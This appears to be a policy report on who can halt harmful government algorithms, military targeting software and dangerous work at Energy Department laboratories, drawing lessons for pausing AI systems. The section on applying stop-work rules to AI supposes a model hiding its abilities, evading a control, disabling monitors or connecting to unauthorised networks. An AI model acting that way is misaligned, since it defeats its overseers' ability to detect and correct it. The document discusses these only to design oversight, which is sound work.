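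The charity and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, filed their case in June 2020. On 3 August government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would suspend the tool, and it did so from 7 August, without a court decision, according to Trendall (2020), in *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*. The Home Office denied that the tool discriminated by race. The tool was suspended about two months after the case was filed, but by then it had processed every visa application for years, according to Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*.

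The Home Office promised to consider unconscious bias and finish a redesign by 30 October. But because no judge had ruled on the use of nationality, the department largely kept control over what would replace the tool. The Dutch case took much longer, but after it the government needed a new legal basis to restart SyRI.

Courts are in some respects well placed to stop a government system, because their rulings are binding and judges do not owe their jobs to the agency that runs it. However, courts cannot open a case themselves. Someone has to find out that the system exists, have the legal right to sue, pay for lawyers and identify a law that the system breaks. Courts cannot stop a system that performs badly but breaks no law.

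### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam stopped its Smart Check model before it came into full use. The model examined applications for social assistance and selected those that needed investigation. It learned from historical data and used 15 data points about each application, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. An employee then checked the selected applications.

When early tests showed bias, the city revised the model and tried it on real applications from April to July 2023. Some bias remained, including against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's description of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

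The city had committed in advance to deciding after the pilot whether the new method was better for its citizens, so it expected that it might stop. Stopping was also much cheaper than ending Robodebt, because the city did not yet depend on the model and had no large sums to repay.

### What the cases have in common

Of the five systems, only Smart Check was clearly AI in the present sense of a model that learned its own rules from data. Robodebt did fixed arithmetic, and MiDAS largely applied fixed rules to records. The visa tool scored people using criteria that included a list of nationalities. SyRI is harder to classify because the Dutch state did not disclose its risk model.

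| System | Earliest dated warning | Who stopped it | Time from warning to stop | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice, November 2014 | Government, during litigation | 5 years | 381,000 or more |
| MiDAS | Agency records, by mid-2014 | The agency, in a year of lawsuits | More than 1 year | 20,965 confirmed by early 2017; up to 40,000 |
| SyRI | Lawsuit, 2018 | Court ruling | About 2 years | Unknown |
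| British visa tool | Lawsuit, June 2020 | Home Office, before a hearing | 2 months | Unknown |
| Smart Check | Bias tests before the April 2023 pilot | The city, after the pilot | More than 3 months | Unknown |

People inside government had the earliest warnings about Robodebt, MiDAS and Smart Check, but only Amsterdam acted on them without being sued. In Australia the warning did not at first reach the department that needed it. In Michigan the evidence was in the agency's own records, so the agency probably did not pay attention to it or was unwilling to act on it. A better way for staff to report problems might have helped in Australia in 2014, but it would have helped less in Michigan, or in Australia after the public criticism began.

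Journalists and auditors helped establish how much damage the systems had done, and their work may have made the systems harder to defend. But they could not order a system to be stopped, and Robodebt continued through nearly three years of bad publicity.

The longest delay was over income averaging, which the government took five years to stop even though anyone could have checked it by hand. Technical complexity therefore does not explain the delay. Errors in a large AI model are much harder to trace, so its operator would have a better excuse for waiting until someone had proved what was wrong.

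These cases are not a representative sample. Four became public controversies, and much of what outsiders know about Smart Check comes from records that Amsterdam released on request. If a caseworker reports a fault and a manager switches the system off that afternoon, the public may never hear of it, so insiders probably succeed more often than the table suggests. Through freedom of information requests, the Guardian learned that British ministers had shut down or dropped at least six AI prototypes for the welfare system, including one meant to speed up disability payments (Booth, 2025, *Welfare system AI pilots dropped over 'false starts'*). Dropping a prototype that does not work well is easier, though, than stopping a system that saves money while harming people.

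Other failures may never have become public. Agencies can also remove information about systems they have already disclosed. EPIC's *A US agency listed an AI immigration tool online* (2026) relays a Christian Science Monitor report that the Department of Health and Human Services removed information about such a tool after the newspaper asked about it. Military systems leave even fewer public records.

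### Maven and the strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The attack killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times put the death toll at 168 or more.

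The US military's Maven command software, made by Palantir, combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed how to do it, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. With its help, the US and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

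Whether Maven contributed to the attack on the school is disputed. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that former military officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor in March that people, not AI, were at fault. The site had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool not connected to the official target database. The note never reached commanders, and staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the database.

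In September, press accounts of an unreleased Pentagon review gave AI a larger role. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the review found outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system had all contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

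These accounts can be reconciled. The false record was older than the campaign, and Maven did not create it. But a system that helps commanders strike so many targets in a day leaves people less time to find such an error. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind a target. The accounts do not establish whether Maven itself proposed the school as a target, a question more than 120 House Democrats put to the Pentagon on 12 March.

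The Pentagon's findings might answer that question, but it had still not released them on 26 November. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. In early July, a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. Lawmakers demanded the findings later that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the nearly finished report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

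Commanders could have rejected the school as a target, because American doctrine has them decide whether to strike and requires them to distinguish civilian from military sites. An optional step called target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder notes that it is unclear whether anyone requested it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

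Much less is known about who could have suspended Maven as a whole, and the press accounts do not identify an official with that specific duty. Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of Central Command, could presumably have ordered a suspension through the chain of command. Both had strong reasons to keep Maven running. Hegseth had promised an "AI-first" strategy in January, and Cooper was publicly praising the military's AI tools less than two weeks into the war.

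The programme has twice lost a supplier and continued. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The Pentagon later ordered the removal of Anthropic's Claude, and in October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the department had already replaced it with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar has an interest in saying this, but if he is right, the military removed a model from its main targeting system without interrupting targeting.

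The department strengthened Maven's position after the strike. In a March memo, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a "program of record" by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, according to International Business Times Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. Programmes with that status normally get their own line in the defence budget, which makes them harder to stop.

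## Stop-work authority and safety offices in the national laboratories

Contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories. The people who can halt dangerous work there range from technicians to the Secretary of Energy, and all of them work for either the contractor doing the work or the department that wants it done.

### The worker's right to stop

The main legal basis for stop-work authority is 10 CFR 851, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Worker Safety and Health Program* (2006). The Department of Energy's *Chronic Beryllium Disease Prevention Program; Worker Safety and Health Program* (2006) explains that Congress required such a rule in a 2002 defence act. The rule covers employees of contractors and subcontractors at the department's sites.

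A worker may decline a task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm and that there is too little time to report it through the normal procedure. A worker may also stop work if they discover that employees are exposed to imminently dangerous conditions "or other serious hazards". The right to stop work is therefore somewhat broader than the right to decline a task, but the worker must use it "in a justifiable and responsible manner" and follow the site's approved procedures. The contractor writes those procedures, and the head of the department's local field office approves them.

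Some laboratories go further, such as Jefferson Lab, whose *Stop Work and Re-Start for Safety Program* gives everyone there the responsibility as well as the authority to stop work when conditions appear hazardous.

The federal rule excludes radiological hazards to the extent that the department's nuclear safety rules already regulate them. Someone in a plutonium building who stops a job because of radiation may therefore have to rely on the laboratory's own procedures for protection.

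### From the safety office to the Secretary

The contractor must employ qualified safety staff. At Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, they include criticality analysts, who work out how much plutonium can be kept in one place without starting a chain reaction. Production staff must stay within the limits these analysts set, so the analysts can hold up a job by withholding their approval. But both groups work for the same company. The standard contract clause, the Department of Energy's *Integration of environment, safety, and health into work planning and execution* (2000), makes the managers in charge of the work responsible for protecting employees.

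The department also places its own staff, called facility representatives, inside hazardous facilities to watch the contractor's daily operations. The Department of Energy's *Facility Representatives* (2021) instructs them to stop work if they find an imminent danger to workers or the public, a condition that could seriously damage the facility or make it unsafe to run, or a potential release of radioactive or chemical effluent above legal limits. This is a duty, whereas workers may choose whether to use their right to stop work.

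Facility representatives are partly insulated from the pressure to produce. They should not prepare budgets or schedules for the buildings they watch, and they should vary their visits so that the contractor cannot predict them. They can order work to stop without going through the chain of command. They can also use a formal dissent procedure if their own managers ignore a concern.

Even so, they belong to the department's line management, and the field office manager can modify their stop-work instructions. The manager authorises them to speak for the department on safety, except where doing so would change the "scope, cost, or schedule" of the work. The standard binds a site only through a departmental order or a contract. The department can revise its orders internally, but it needs a formal rulemaking to change 10 CFR 851.

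The contracting officer, who administers the laboratory's contract for the department, can stop all or part of the work. The clause allows this if the contractor fails to correct a breach of safety requirements, or if its conduct causes substantial harm or imminent danger. The same officer decides when work may resume, and the clause sets no test for that decision. The contractor gets no extra time or fee for the delay. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Stop Work and Shutdown Authority* describes a contract under which any Energy Department employee may stop work that causes substantial harm or imminent danger, but only the contracting officer may stop work for other reasons.

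The laboratory director, as head of the organisation doing the work, can pause an entire facility without first finding that anyone broke a rule. The Secretary of Energy can also require work to stop by issuing a compliance order under 10 CFR 851, even if the violation is only a potential one. The order normally takes effect immediately. The contractor has 15 days to ask the Secretary to change or withdraw it, but must obey it in the meantime. The contractor must also post a copy near where the problem occurred, so the workers there can see it.

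### The Office of Enterprise Assessments

The Office of Enterprise Assessments, the department's internal inspectorate, examines nuclear safety, worker safety, physical security, cybersecurity and emergency management across the department. Its Office of Enforcement investigates contractors that may have broken the rules. Enterprise Assessments has no line management authority over the laboratories.

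The department can impose a civil penalty of up to $121,876 for each violation of 10 CFR 851 by a contractor that the government indemnifies against nuclear accidents, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. It can reduce the contractor's fee instead, but it cannot do both for the same violation. For some contractors named in the statute, total penalties in a year cannot exceed the fees the department paid them that year. The enforcement office can also negotiate a consent order, in which the contractor agrees to a remedy. Only the Secretary, who is also responsible for the laboratories' output, can issue a compliance order.

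Ten of the office's 18 enforcement outcomes in fiscal year 2025 were enforcement letters, according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025). Four were preliminary notices of violation, and the other four were consent orders or settlements. The number of investigations and outcomes rose that year even though the office had lost many staff.

Letter NEL-2026-01, from July 2026, shows how mild the result can be. In it, the Department of Energy (2026) described an event at Los Alamos on 8 May 2024. A worker taking apart a small spacecraft heater unit, which contained capsules of plutonium-238, noticed a graphite-like powder on one glove. The worker scanned the gloves and detected radioactivity.

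The worker noticed the problem quickly, but Triad National Security, the company that runs Los Alamos, took six days to recognise that a leaking capsule might have put the building over its low limit for loose radioactive material. The delay occurred because Triad's procedures did not cover a breached capsule in that building. Triad had left the capsules out of the building's inventory because it counted them as sealed.

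A later analysis found that the capsule had not failed. Investigators still found that Triad had treated the capsules as sealed sources when calculating the building's hazard, but not when deciding which sources needed routine leak checks. Triad also never updated its study of the causes, which it had finished a year before the laboratory analysis of the capsules.

The letter arrived more than two years after the event, "imposes no requirements" on Triad, and contains no request for a reply. That may be proportionate for a capsule that did not leak, and the enforcement office said it would continue to monitor the company. But Triad's record contains other cases. The Department of Energy's *Enforcement Letter, Triad National Security, LLC* (2026), which the office had sent two days earlier, concerns a worker injured during the removal of gravel from a roof. In August the Department of Energy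 (2026) announced an investigation of an electrical arc flash that had injured someone at the laboratory in February.

### The 2013 pause at Los Alamos

On 27 June 2013 the director of Los Alamos, Charles McMillan, paused work in PF-4, the building where the United States makes and tests the plutonium cores of nuclear warheads. A different contractor, Los Alamos National Security, ran the laboratory at the time.

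The concern was criticality, an accidental chain reaction that releases a burst of deadly radiation. The analysts who worked to prevent one had been leaving since 2011. Only two remained when the pause began, although the contractor later estimated that it needed about 25, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Enterprise Assessments Review of the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2016). As analysts left, violations increased. A trade press report republished by the Los Alamos Study Group counted 15 in the first half of 2013, nearly as many as in all of 2011 or 2012.

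In May, staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reviewed the criticality programme and found significant breaches of the department's requirements, some of them long-standing. The board reported the breaches to the Secretary in July (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2013). The laboratory first paused work in one room, where the board's staff had found nuclear material stored against the rules. McMillan then extended the pause to the whole facility.

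Official letters present this as the director's decision. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2013), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, told the board that McMillan had acted as a precaution because of concerns shared by the laboratory and the government. The Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017) reports that four federal safety experts warned Neile Miller, the administration's acting head, that Los Alamos had too few people who knew how to prevent a chain reaction. Miller then called McMillan and recommended an immediate shutdown.

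Miller recalled that McMillan was reluctant at first and thought the laboratory could fix the problems while it kept working. During the call McMillan became more open to closing the facility, and he did so within a day. This is mainly Miller's account, and McMillan declined to be interviewed. But another senior safety official also said McMillan had not realised how serious the problem was until officials in Washington stepped in. McMillan gave the order as director, but he probably would not have given it that day without the call.

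Miller was in charge of warhead production, so the pressure to stop came from an official whose own programme would suffer. That is unusual, and may be partly because the hazard was criticality, which Miller called "one of those trigger words" that get immediate attention from the people responsible for nuclear weapons.

In the first week of the pause, managers stopped all programme work with nuclear materials but let staff move and process material where necessary to leave it safe and stable, according to Davis and Verhaagen (2013), in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending July 5, 2013*. Stopping a process abruptly can be dangerous. A former federal nuclear safety chief told the Center for Public Integrity about an operator who saw liquids in a stirring machine forming a critical mass and switched the machine off, which made the problem worse.

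Restarting took years. The National Nuclear Security Administration required the laboratory to meet seven conditions. For example, procedures had to include the important criticality limits and work as written, labels had to identify nuclear material properly, and the people who handled it had to take refresher training. Staff walked through about 300 procedures to check them. McMillan or a senior manager then released operations one at a time, beginning with work that involved small amounts of plutonium. The shortage of analysts that had helped cause the pause also slowed the recovery.

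Some riskier operations also needed a federal readiness assessment. The Secretary asked Enterprise Assessments to review the restart, and its inspectors observed two of these assessments in 2015. They judged that the laboratory was doing the resumed work safely, but found that managers had sharply cut the resources for maintaining improvements in operations that had already restarted.

The Center for Public Integrity found that the pause caused Los Alamos to miss 29 planned tests of warhead cores, and that an internal laboratory report estimated its cost in lost productivity at more than $1 million a day. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz and the head of the nuclear administration flew to Los Alamos in 2014 to stress that restarting was "a very high priority". Moniz also told McMillan that some senior managers had reacted unsatisfactorily.

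In March 2017 the administration's head announced that PF-4 had resumed all plutonium activities after three years. That June, however, the laboratory still lacked federal permission to work with plutonium liquids, so some of the most hazardous work had been stopped for four years. The staffing problem behind the pause also remained. The laboratory had 10 of the 27 fully qualified criticality engineers it needed, according to a safety board report from February.

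### Whether workers use the right

Senior officials ordered the 2013 pause. Little good evidence exists on how often ordinary workers stop a job, because brief stops rarely become public.

Production pressure is better documented. A 2013 Los Alamos study described by the Center for Public Integrity found nearly three leaks a month from PF-4's gloveboxes, the sealed containers with built-in gloves in which staff handle plutonium. Avoidable errors often caused the leaks, and sometimes the people operating or supervising the equipment had "accepted risk" or rushed to meet a deadline. Late that year, experts commissioned by the laboratory listed nine weaknesses in its safety culture that came from a focus on production. Workers said deadlines were typically tied to financial bonuses.

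Safety staff face the same pressure. In 2017, the laboratory's criticality safety chief and a federal colleague told another laboratory that "Operations always wants it yesterday" and that managers had to protect analysts from the demands of production staff.

There were signs of improvement after the pause. In 2015, workers at PF-4 told Enterprise Assessments inspectors that they would pause work if conditions changed or a procedure caused problems. But what workers tell a federal inspector may differ from what they do near a deadline. Ten years later, the office reviewed how sites across the department handle safety problems and found extensive weaknesses in how they involve workers in identifying those problems.

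Fear of reprisal is harder to measure than production pressure. 10 CFR 851 forbids reprisals, but the number of stops doesn't show whether workers still fear them. A low number could mean that the work is safe, that workers miss the hazards, or that they are afraid to speak. The reviews of Los Alamos explain why someone might hesitate to stop work, but they don't establish how many people hesitated.

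### Changes to the department's safety rules since 2025

In July 2026, the text of 10 CFR 851 still included the worker's right to stop work. The changes have mostly been to the rules and offices around that right.

In November 2025 the Department of Energy moved its inspectorate, Enterprise Assessments, into its Office of Management (*Briefing on DOE Realignment*, 2025). The inspectorate had previously reported directly to the Secretary's office, and the department's *About the Office of Enterprise Assessments* gave this as the reason it was independent. The inspectorate still does not answer to the laboratories' programme managers, and the department's *Mission* still describes it as organisationally independent. But there is now an additional layer of management between its findings and the Secretary, who alone can issue a compliance order. The same reorganisation abolished the department's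 ombudsman office.

*As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the department has also stopped using the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable". Under this principle, facilities try to reduce even doses that are already below the legal limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power, has proposed to drop it too. The commission's chairman says the change removes ambiguity and leaves the dose limits alone. Without the principle, though, someone in a laboratory has a harder time objecting to a dose that is avoidable but legal.

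Other changes concern speed. The Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-1271-2025* (2025) responds to an executive order to revise the department's rules and practices for testing reactors, but it keeps a readiness review before a facility starts operating. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026) reports that the Secretary also directed the department to hold independent reviews only at certain decision points for projects costing between $300 million and $1 billion. The revised order that would put this into effect was on hold in March 2026. In August the department announced new operating directives for its laboratories, plants and sites, describing them as part of a broader modernisation in *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026).

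It is too early to know whether these changes have made the laboratories more dangerous. Los Alamos had serious problems under the older rules, and simpler rules may be easier to follow. But with fewer reviews, finding hazards depends more on the people who work closest to them.

### Stops from outside the programme

Spaceflight offers two ways to put this power in the hands of people who do not answer for the schedule.

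The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had hit its wing during launch. Engineers tried to get images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The accident investigation board objected that the shuttle programme could waive its own technical requirements while also being responsible for cost and schedule. It recommended that an independent authority, funded by NASA's headquarters, control those requirements and any exceptions to them.

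NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, whose funding and chain of command are separate from those of the programmes. A programme manager needs the relevant authority's approval for an exception to a technical requirement. If they disagree, the dispute moves up both chains of command and can reach NASA's administrator.

NASA's administrator can still overrule the agency's engineering and safety officials. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again come off the fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch, and the crew returned safely in July. The officials' separate reporting chain ensured that Griffin heard their objection and had to take responsibility for the decision.

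A range safety officer has more direct power. At a launch site such as Cape Canaveral, the officer works for the range, not the organisation launching the rocket. Before launch, specialists calculate how far the rocket can stray without endangering people on the ground. If the rocket crosses those limits, the officer sends a command that destroys it. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the range safety officer destroyed its two boosters, which were still flying.

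The officer does not have to weigh the value of the mission during the flight, because the limits are set before launch. On many rockets an onboard computer now makes the decision, which also removes the delay of a human response. The destruct mechanism still has to work, though, and when SpaceX's Starship went out of control in April 2023, the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up after its destruct charges fired.

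### Applying stop-work rules to AI

10 CFR 851 would do little to help someone halt a dangerous AI model. It defines a workplace hazard as something that could cause illness, injury or death, and the right to stop work covers hazards to employees. An electrician in a laboratory's computing hall could refuse to work on a live panel, but an engineer who suspected that the model running there was hiding its abilities probably could not rely on the rule, because any harm would most likely fall on people elsewhere.

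The engineer would also have weaker evidence. The worker at Los Alamos saw powder on a glove, and a detector confirmed that it was radioactive. An AI engineer might see only a few lines in a log showing that a model had opened a file it did not need. The cause could be a software bug, a badly written instruction or an attempt to get around a control, and no instrument can reliably distinguish them. Even with its stronger evidence, Triad took six days to see what the finding might mean for the building. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the word "criticality" that would prompt a senior official to call.

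Laboratories could reduce this problem by deciding in advance which signs require a stop, as rocket ranges do. For an AI system, the signs might include a loss of logging, a disabled monitor or a connection to an unauthorised network. An engineer could act on any of them without first proving what the model was trying to do. But these signs would miss a model that causes harm while staying within its permissions. Nobody can yet calculate a safe boundary for a model's behaviour as precisely as for a rocket's path.

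A laboratory could also require work to stop when its number of qualified AI evaluators falls below a set minimum. It can count evaluators even when it cannot interpret a log. PF-4 became more dangerous partly because only two people were still able to judge its work. In 2013 a minimum staffing rule would have halted PF-4 earlier, and nobody would have had to persuade the director.

An AI training run is in some ways easier to pause than a plutonium operation, because the operator can save the model's state and continue later without having to make hazardous material safe first. A false alarm may waste only some computing time, which strengthens the case for proposals to let any engineer pause a run. But an AI operator might also be able to restart with a single command, whereas McMillan had to release operations one by one against seven conditions.

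The facility representative may be the most useful model for AI. The department's standard lets a field office manager assign one to any facility that could pose a significant risk to the public, or that is crucial to the mission and needs this oversight. A large AI computing hall could arguably qualify without a new law. The representative's duty to stop work also covers imminent danger to the public, which the worker's right does not. But the representative would need direct access to logs and test results, because walking around a computing hall reveals very little about a model. New representatives take about 18 months to qualify for existing facilities, and the department would first have to decide what an AI representative should know.

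## The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board: outside review without the power to stop

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) answers to neither the Energy Department nor its contractors, unlike the people who can halt work at the nuclear weapons sites. The President nominates its members, up to five experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate confirms them. They can inspect the sites and summon witnesses, but they can only advise on safety measures. Congress chose this arrangement in 1988, after considering a bill that would have let an outside official shut the sites down.

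### A weapons complex that policed itself

Civilian nuclear power stations answered to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the weapons complex had no outside regulator. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009) explains how that changed. The Library of Congress produced this history under an agreement with the board, so it is detailed but sympathetic.

In 1985 a report ordered by Energy Secretary John Herrington called the department's environmental, safety and health work "a disgrace". Many people thought senior managers ignored the safety offices except in a crisis. Herrington merged these offices under a new assistant secretary, separate from the managers who produced weapons. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, he also asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the department's largest reactors, which made plutonium and tritium for warheads.

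The Academy's experts reported in October 1987 that the American reactors did not share Chernobyl's inherent instability, but that nobody knew enough about how they would behave in certain severe accidents that civilian plants had to withstand, such as a loss of coolant. The experts also described "a loose-knit system of largely self-regulated contractors", in which the department relied almost entirely on the contractors to identify safety problems and suggest remedies, partly because its own staff had less technical experience than the contractors.

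On the Academy's advice, Herrington set up a committee of outside experts. Its members worked part-time, Herrington chose them, and they could only advise.

Earlier advisers had achieved little. In the late 1950s a committee called a containment dome "essential" for the N-reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, but the government built the reactor without one. A 1966 report urged major safety reforms, and officials kept it from the public for 21 years. From 1979 to 1986, four reactors at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina ran at power levels well above what their emergency cooling could have handled in an accident. The department began reducing power in late 1986, under pressure from the Academy's experts and a Senate committee. Critics cited the delay as proof that the department could not police itself. The episode also suggests that advice is more effective when legislators are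 paying attention.

### The fight over the power to stop

By mid-1987 even Herrington accepted that the department needed permanent, independent safety advice. The dispute was about how much power the new body should have.

Representative Norman Dicks, a Democrat from Washington state, wanted an agency outside the operator, run by a single administrator with binding authority to stop work. His bill would have let the administrator suspend operations or construction at any defence nuclear facility after finding that public health and safety were "not reasonably protected", and set limits on radioactive emissions.

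Another bill would have given the job to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which did not want it. The commission cited its limited resources, the technical differences between civilian and military plants, and its lack of experience with weapons production. It also wanted to keep civilian and military nuclear work clearly separate.

Senator John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, proposed a three-member board. He described its recommendations as advisory and said it could not shut anything down. But critics read the bill as requiring the President's agreement before the Secretary of Energy could reject a recommendation about preventing an accident. Glenn said this requirement was meant for rare disagreements over important or urgent matters.

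Supporters of a strong body argued that Congress would otherwise create another "toothless tiger", whose advice the Secretary could ignore, as earlier Secretaries had. They also argued that a department judged mainly on production could not be trusted to decide when production had become too dangerous.

The department, Pentagon officials and their allies on the Senate Armed Services Committee feared that an outside body would interfere with national defence. Warheads need tritium, which decays at about 5 percent a year, and Savannah River was the only American source. They argued that without new tritium the country would be "unilaterally disarming". But a halt of a few months would have reduced the stockpile only slightly, so this was a much stronger argument against a shutdown of several years than against any power to order a halt.

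They also objected that a zealous board might make the department spend its limited funds on small improvements to old plants that it would do better to replace. And if the law defined the board's duties too loosely, they argued, opponents of nuclear weapons could sue to force the board to use its full powers. Defenders of the department conceded that its pollution record was terrible, but said that its record on accidents and injuries was much better and that environmental regulators already dealt with the pollution.

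The two sides also disagreed about whether public scrutiny would force a Secretary to take the board seriously. Joseph Salgado, the department's under secretary, argued that it would. Glenn was less confident because much of what the board and the department needed to discuss was classified, and he wanted presidential review as a safeguard.

The Armed Services Committee rewrote Glenn's bill in November 1987. It limited the President's role mainly to urgent dangers and adopted the civilian standard of "adequate protection", which does not require removing every risk. The final law also required the board to consider whether its recommendations were technically and economically feasible. In return, Glenn's side kept much of the board's independence. The President, not the Secretary, would appoint the members, and they would choose what to investigate.

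The bill then stalled for months until Congress put its provisions into the annual defence authorisation act, which President Reagan signed on 29 September 1988. Glenn called the new law "a scaled-down version of my proposal". It enlarged the board to five members and required the board to report in its fifth year on whether its powers needed to change. In 1989, before the board had started work, Representative David Skaggs of Colorado drafted an amendment to give it enforcement powers.

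### How a recommendation works

The Secretary of Energy both operates and regulates the facilities, a conflict of interest that is explicit in the law. The *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (DNFSB, 2021) gives the board the mission of advising the Secretary "as operator and regulator" of the facilities. To obtain information, the board can issue subpoenas, station inspectors at the sites and impose reporting requirements that bind the Secretary. But it cannot delay the construction of a new facility, even if it thinks the design is unsafe. It also needs three members to act formally, so vacancies alone can prevent it from issuing recommendations.

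Section 2286d of title 42, the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations*, sets out what happens when the board finds a problem.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The board sends a draft; the Secretary may comment | 30 days | At the board's discretion |
| Publication | The board publishes the final recommendation and invites comments | "Promptly" | None |
| Reply | The Secretary accepts or rejects it, in whole or in part | 45 days after publication | Up to 45 days |
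| Reaffirmation, if rejected | The board repeats or revises the recommendation | No deadline | None |
| Final decision, if rejected | The Secretary decides and publishes the reasons | 30 days after hearing from the board | None |
| Implementation plan | The Secretary plans the accepted measures | 90 days after publication of the final decision | 45 days, with notice to Congress |
| Completion | The Secretary carries out the plan | 1 year after sending the plan | No limit, with a report to Congress |

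Congress added the draft stage in 2013. It lets the department correct mistakes before the board finalizes a recommendation, but it also gives officials a month to argue for weaker wording before the public sees anything.

If the Secretary rejects a recommendation twice, the procedure ends with a written explanation to six congressional committees. Even if the Secretary accepts a recommendation, the department might not carry it out. The Secretary can later decide that a measure is impracticable for budgetary reasons, or that it would affect the department's ability to meet the annual requirements for the warhead stockpile. The Secretary must report that decision to the President and the same committees, but the statutory section does not require the President to act.

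If the Secretary accepts a recommendation, the deadlines allow 30 days for the draft, 45 for the reply, 90 for the plan and a year to finish the work. That adds up to 530 days, or more than 17 months. The two 45-day extensions would bring the total to 620 days, and the department can take longer if it explains the delay to Congress.

This is far too slow for a fault in an AI model. Suppose a similar board had sent the benefits agency a draft on 1 April, soon after the March update that made its fraud model freeze the wrong payments. The agency's plan would have been due on 13 September, and the repair a year after that. The supplier could have replaced the model many times by then. Slow advice about a plutonium building is likely to remain relevant because the building stands for decades, but advice about one version of a model could be out of date before the agency had to reply.

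These time limits are maximums, and the Secretary may act as soon as the draft arrives. The procedure could also work reasonably well for AI problems that persist from one model to the next, such as poor testing standards or a shortage of qualified evaluators. But people would keep losing payments during the procedure unless someone else ordered a halt.

The board came to prefer letters that required the department to report on a safety issue over formal recommendations. Before 1995 it issued 31 recommendations and 17 such letters. From 1995 to 2002 it issued 14 recommendations and 72 letters. According to Offenhauer, the board found that the department responded faster to the letters. Board members and staff also raise problems in conversation, and the department often fixes them without a formal recommendation. Some observers worried that the public might never hear of these problems, because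 the publication rules do not cover informal advice.

### Imminent or severe threats

The board can use a faster procedure if it decides that a recommendation concerns an "imminent or severe threat" to public health and safety. It skips the draft stage and sends the recommendation to the Secretary of Energy and the President at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense for information. The Secretary of Energy advises the President, who decides whether to accept the recommendation.

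After the President receives the recommendation, the board must promptly publish it and send it to the six committees. The President must promptly tell the committees the decision and the reasons for it. The U.S. Code exempts classified information from publication but not from the duty to inform the committees, so a few members of Congress should learn of the danger even if the public does not.

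The Senate committee that drafted this procedure had a case like the overpowered Savannah River reactors in mind. The procedure improves on the ordinary one by taking the decision away from the official who runs the facility. But the President has no deadline, and the work can continue until the President decides. The President may also want the warheads as much as the Secretary does. If the White House had ordered a government AI project, this procedure would leave the decision to the project's main sponsor.

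### The Rocky Flats restart law

Congress gave the board binding power at one plant, Rocky Flats in Colorado. The plant made the plutonium cores of warheads until the department suspended its operations in November 1989 (GAO, *Nuclear Weapons Complex*, 1992). The following April, the department disclosed that about 62 pounds (28 kilograms) of plutonium had collected in the plant's ventilation ducts. An official there said that, on the most conservative assumptions, a chain reaction was impossible with less than 400 grams. The ducts held about 70 times that amount, though it was spread among several buildings.

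The department planned to reopen the plant one building at a time. In December 1991 Congress made each restart depend on the board. Under section 3133 of Public Law 102-190, reproduced in DNFSB's *Board Enabling Legislation*, the Secretary "may not resume plutonium operations" in a building until the board determines that the Secretary's response to three earlier recommendations adequately protects public health and safety there. Two of the recommendations concerned safety standards, and the third called for a systematic check of the plant's old buildings against current requirements.

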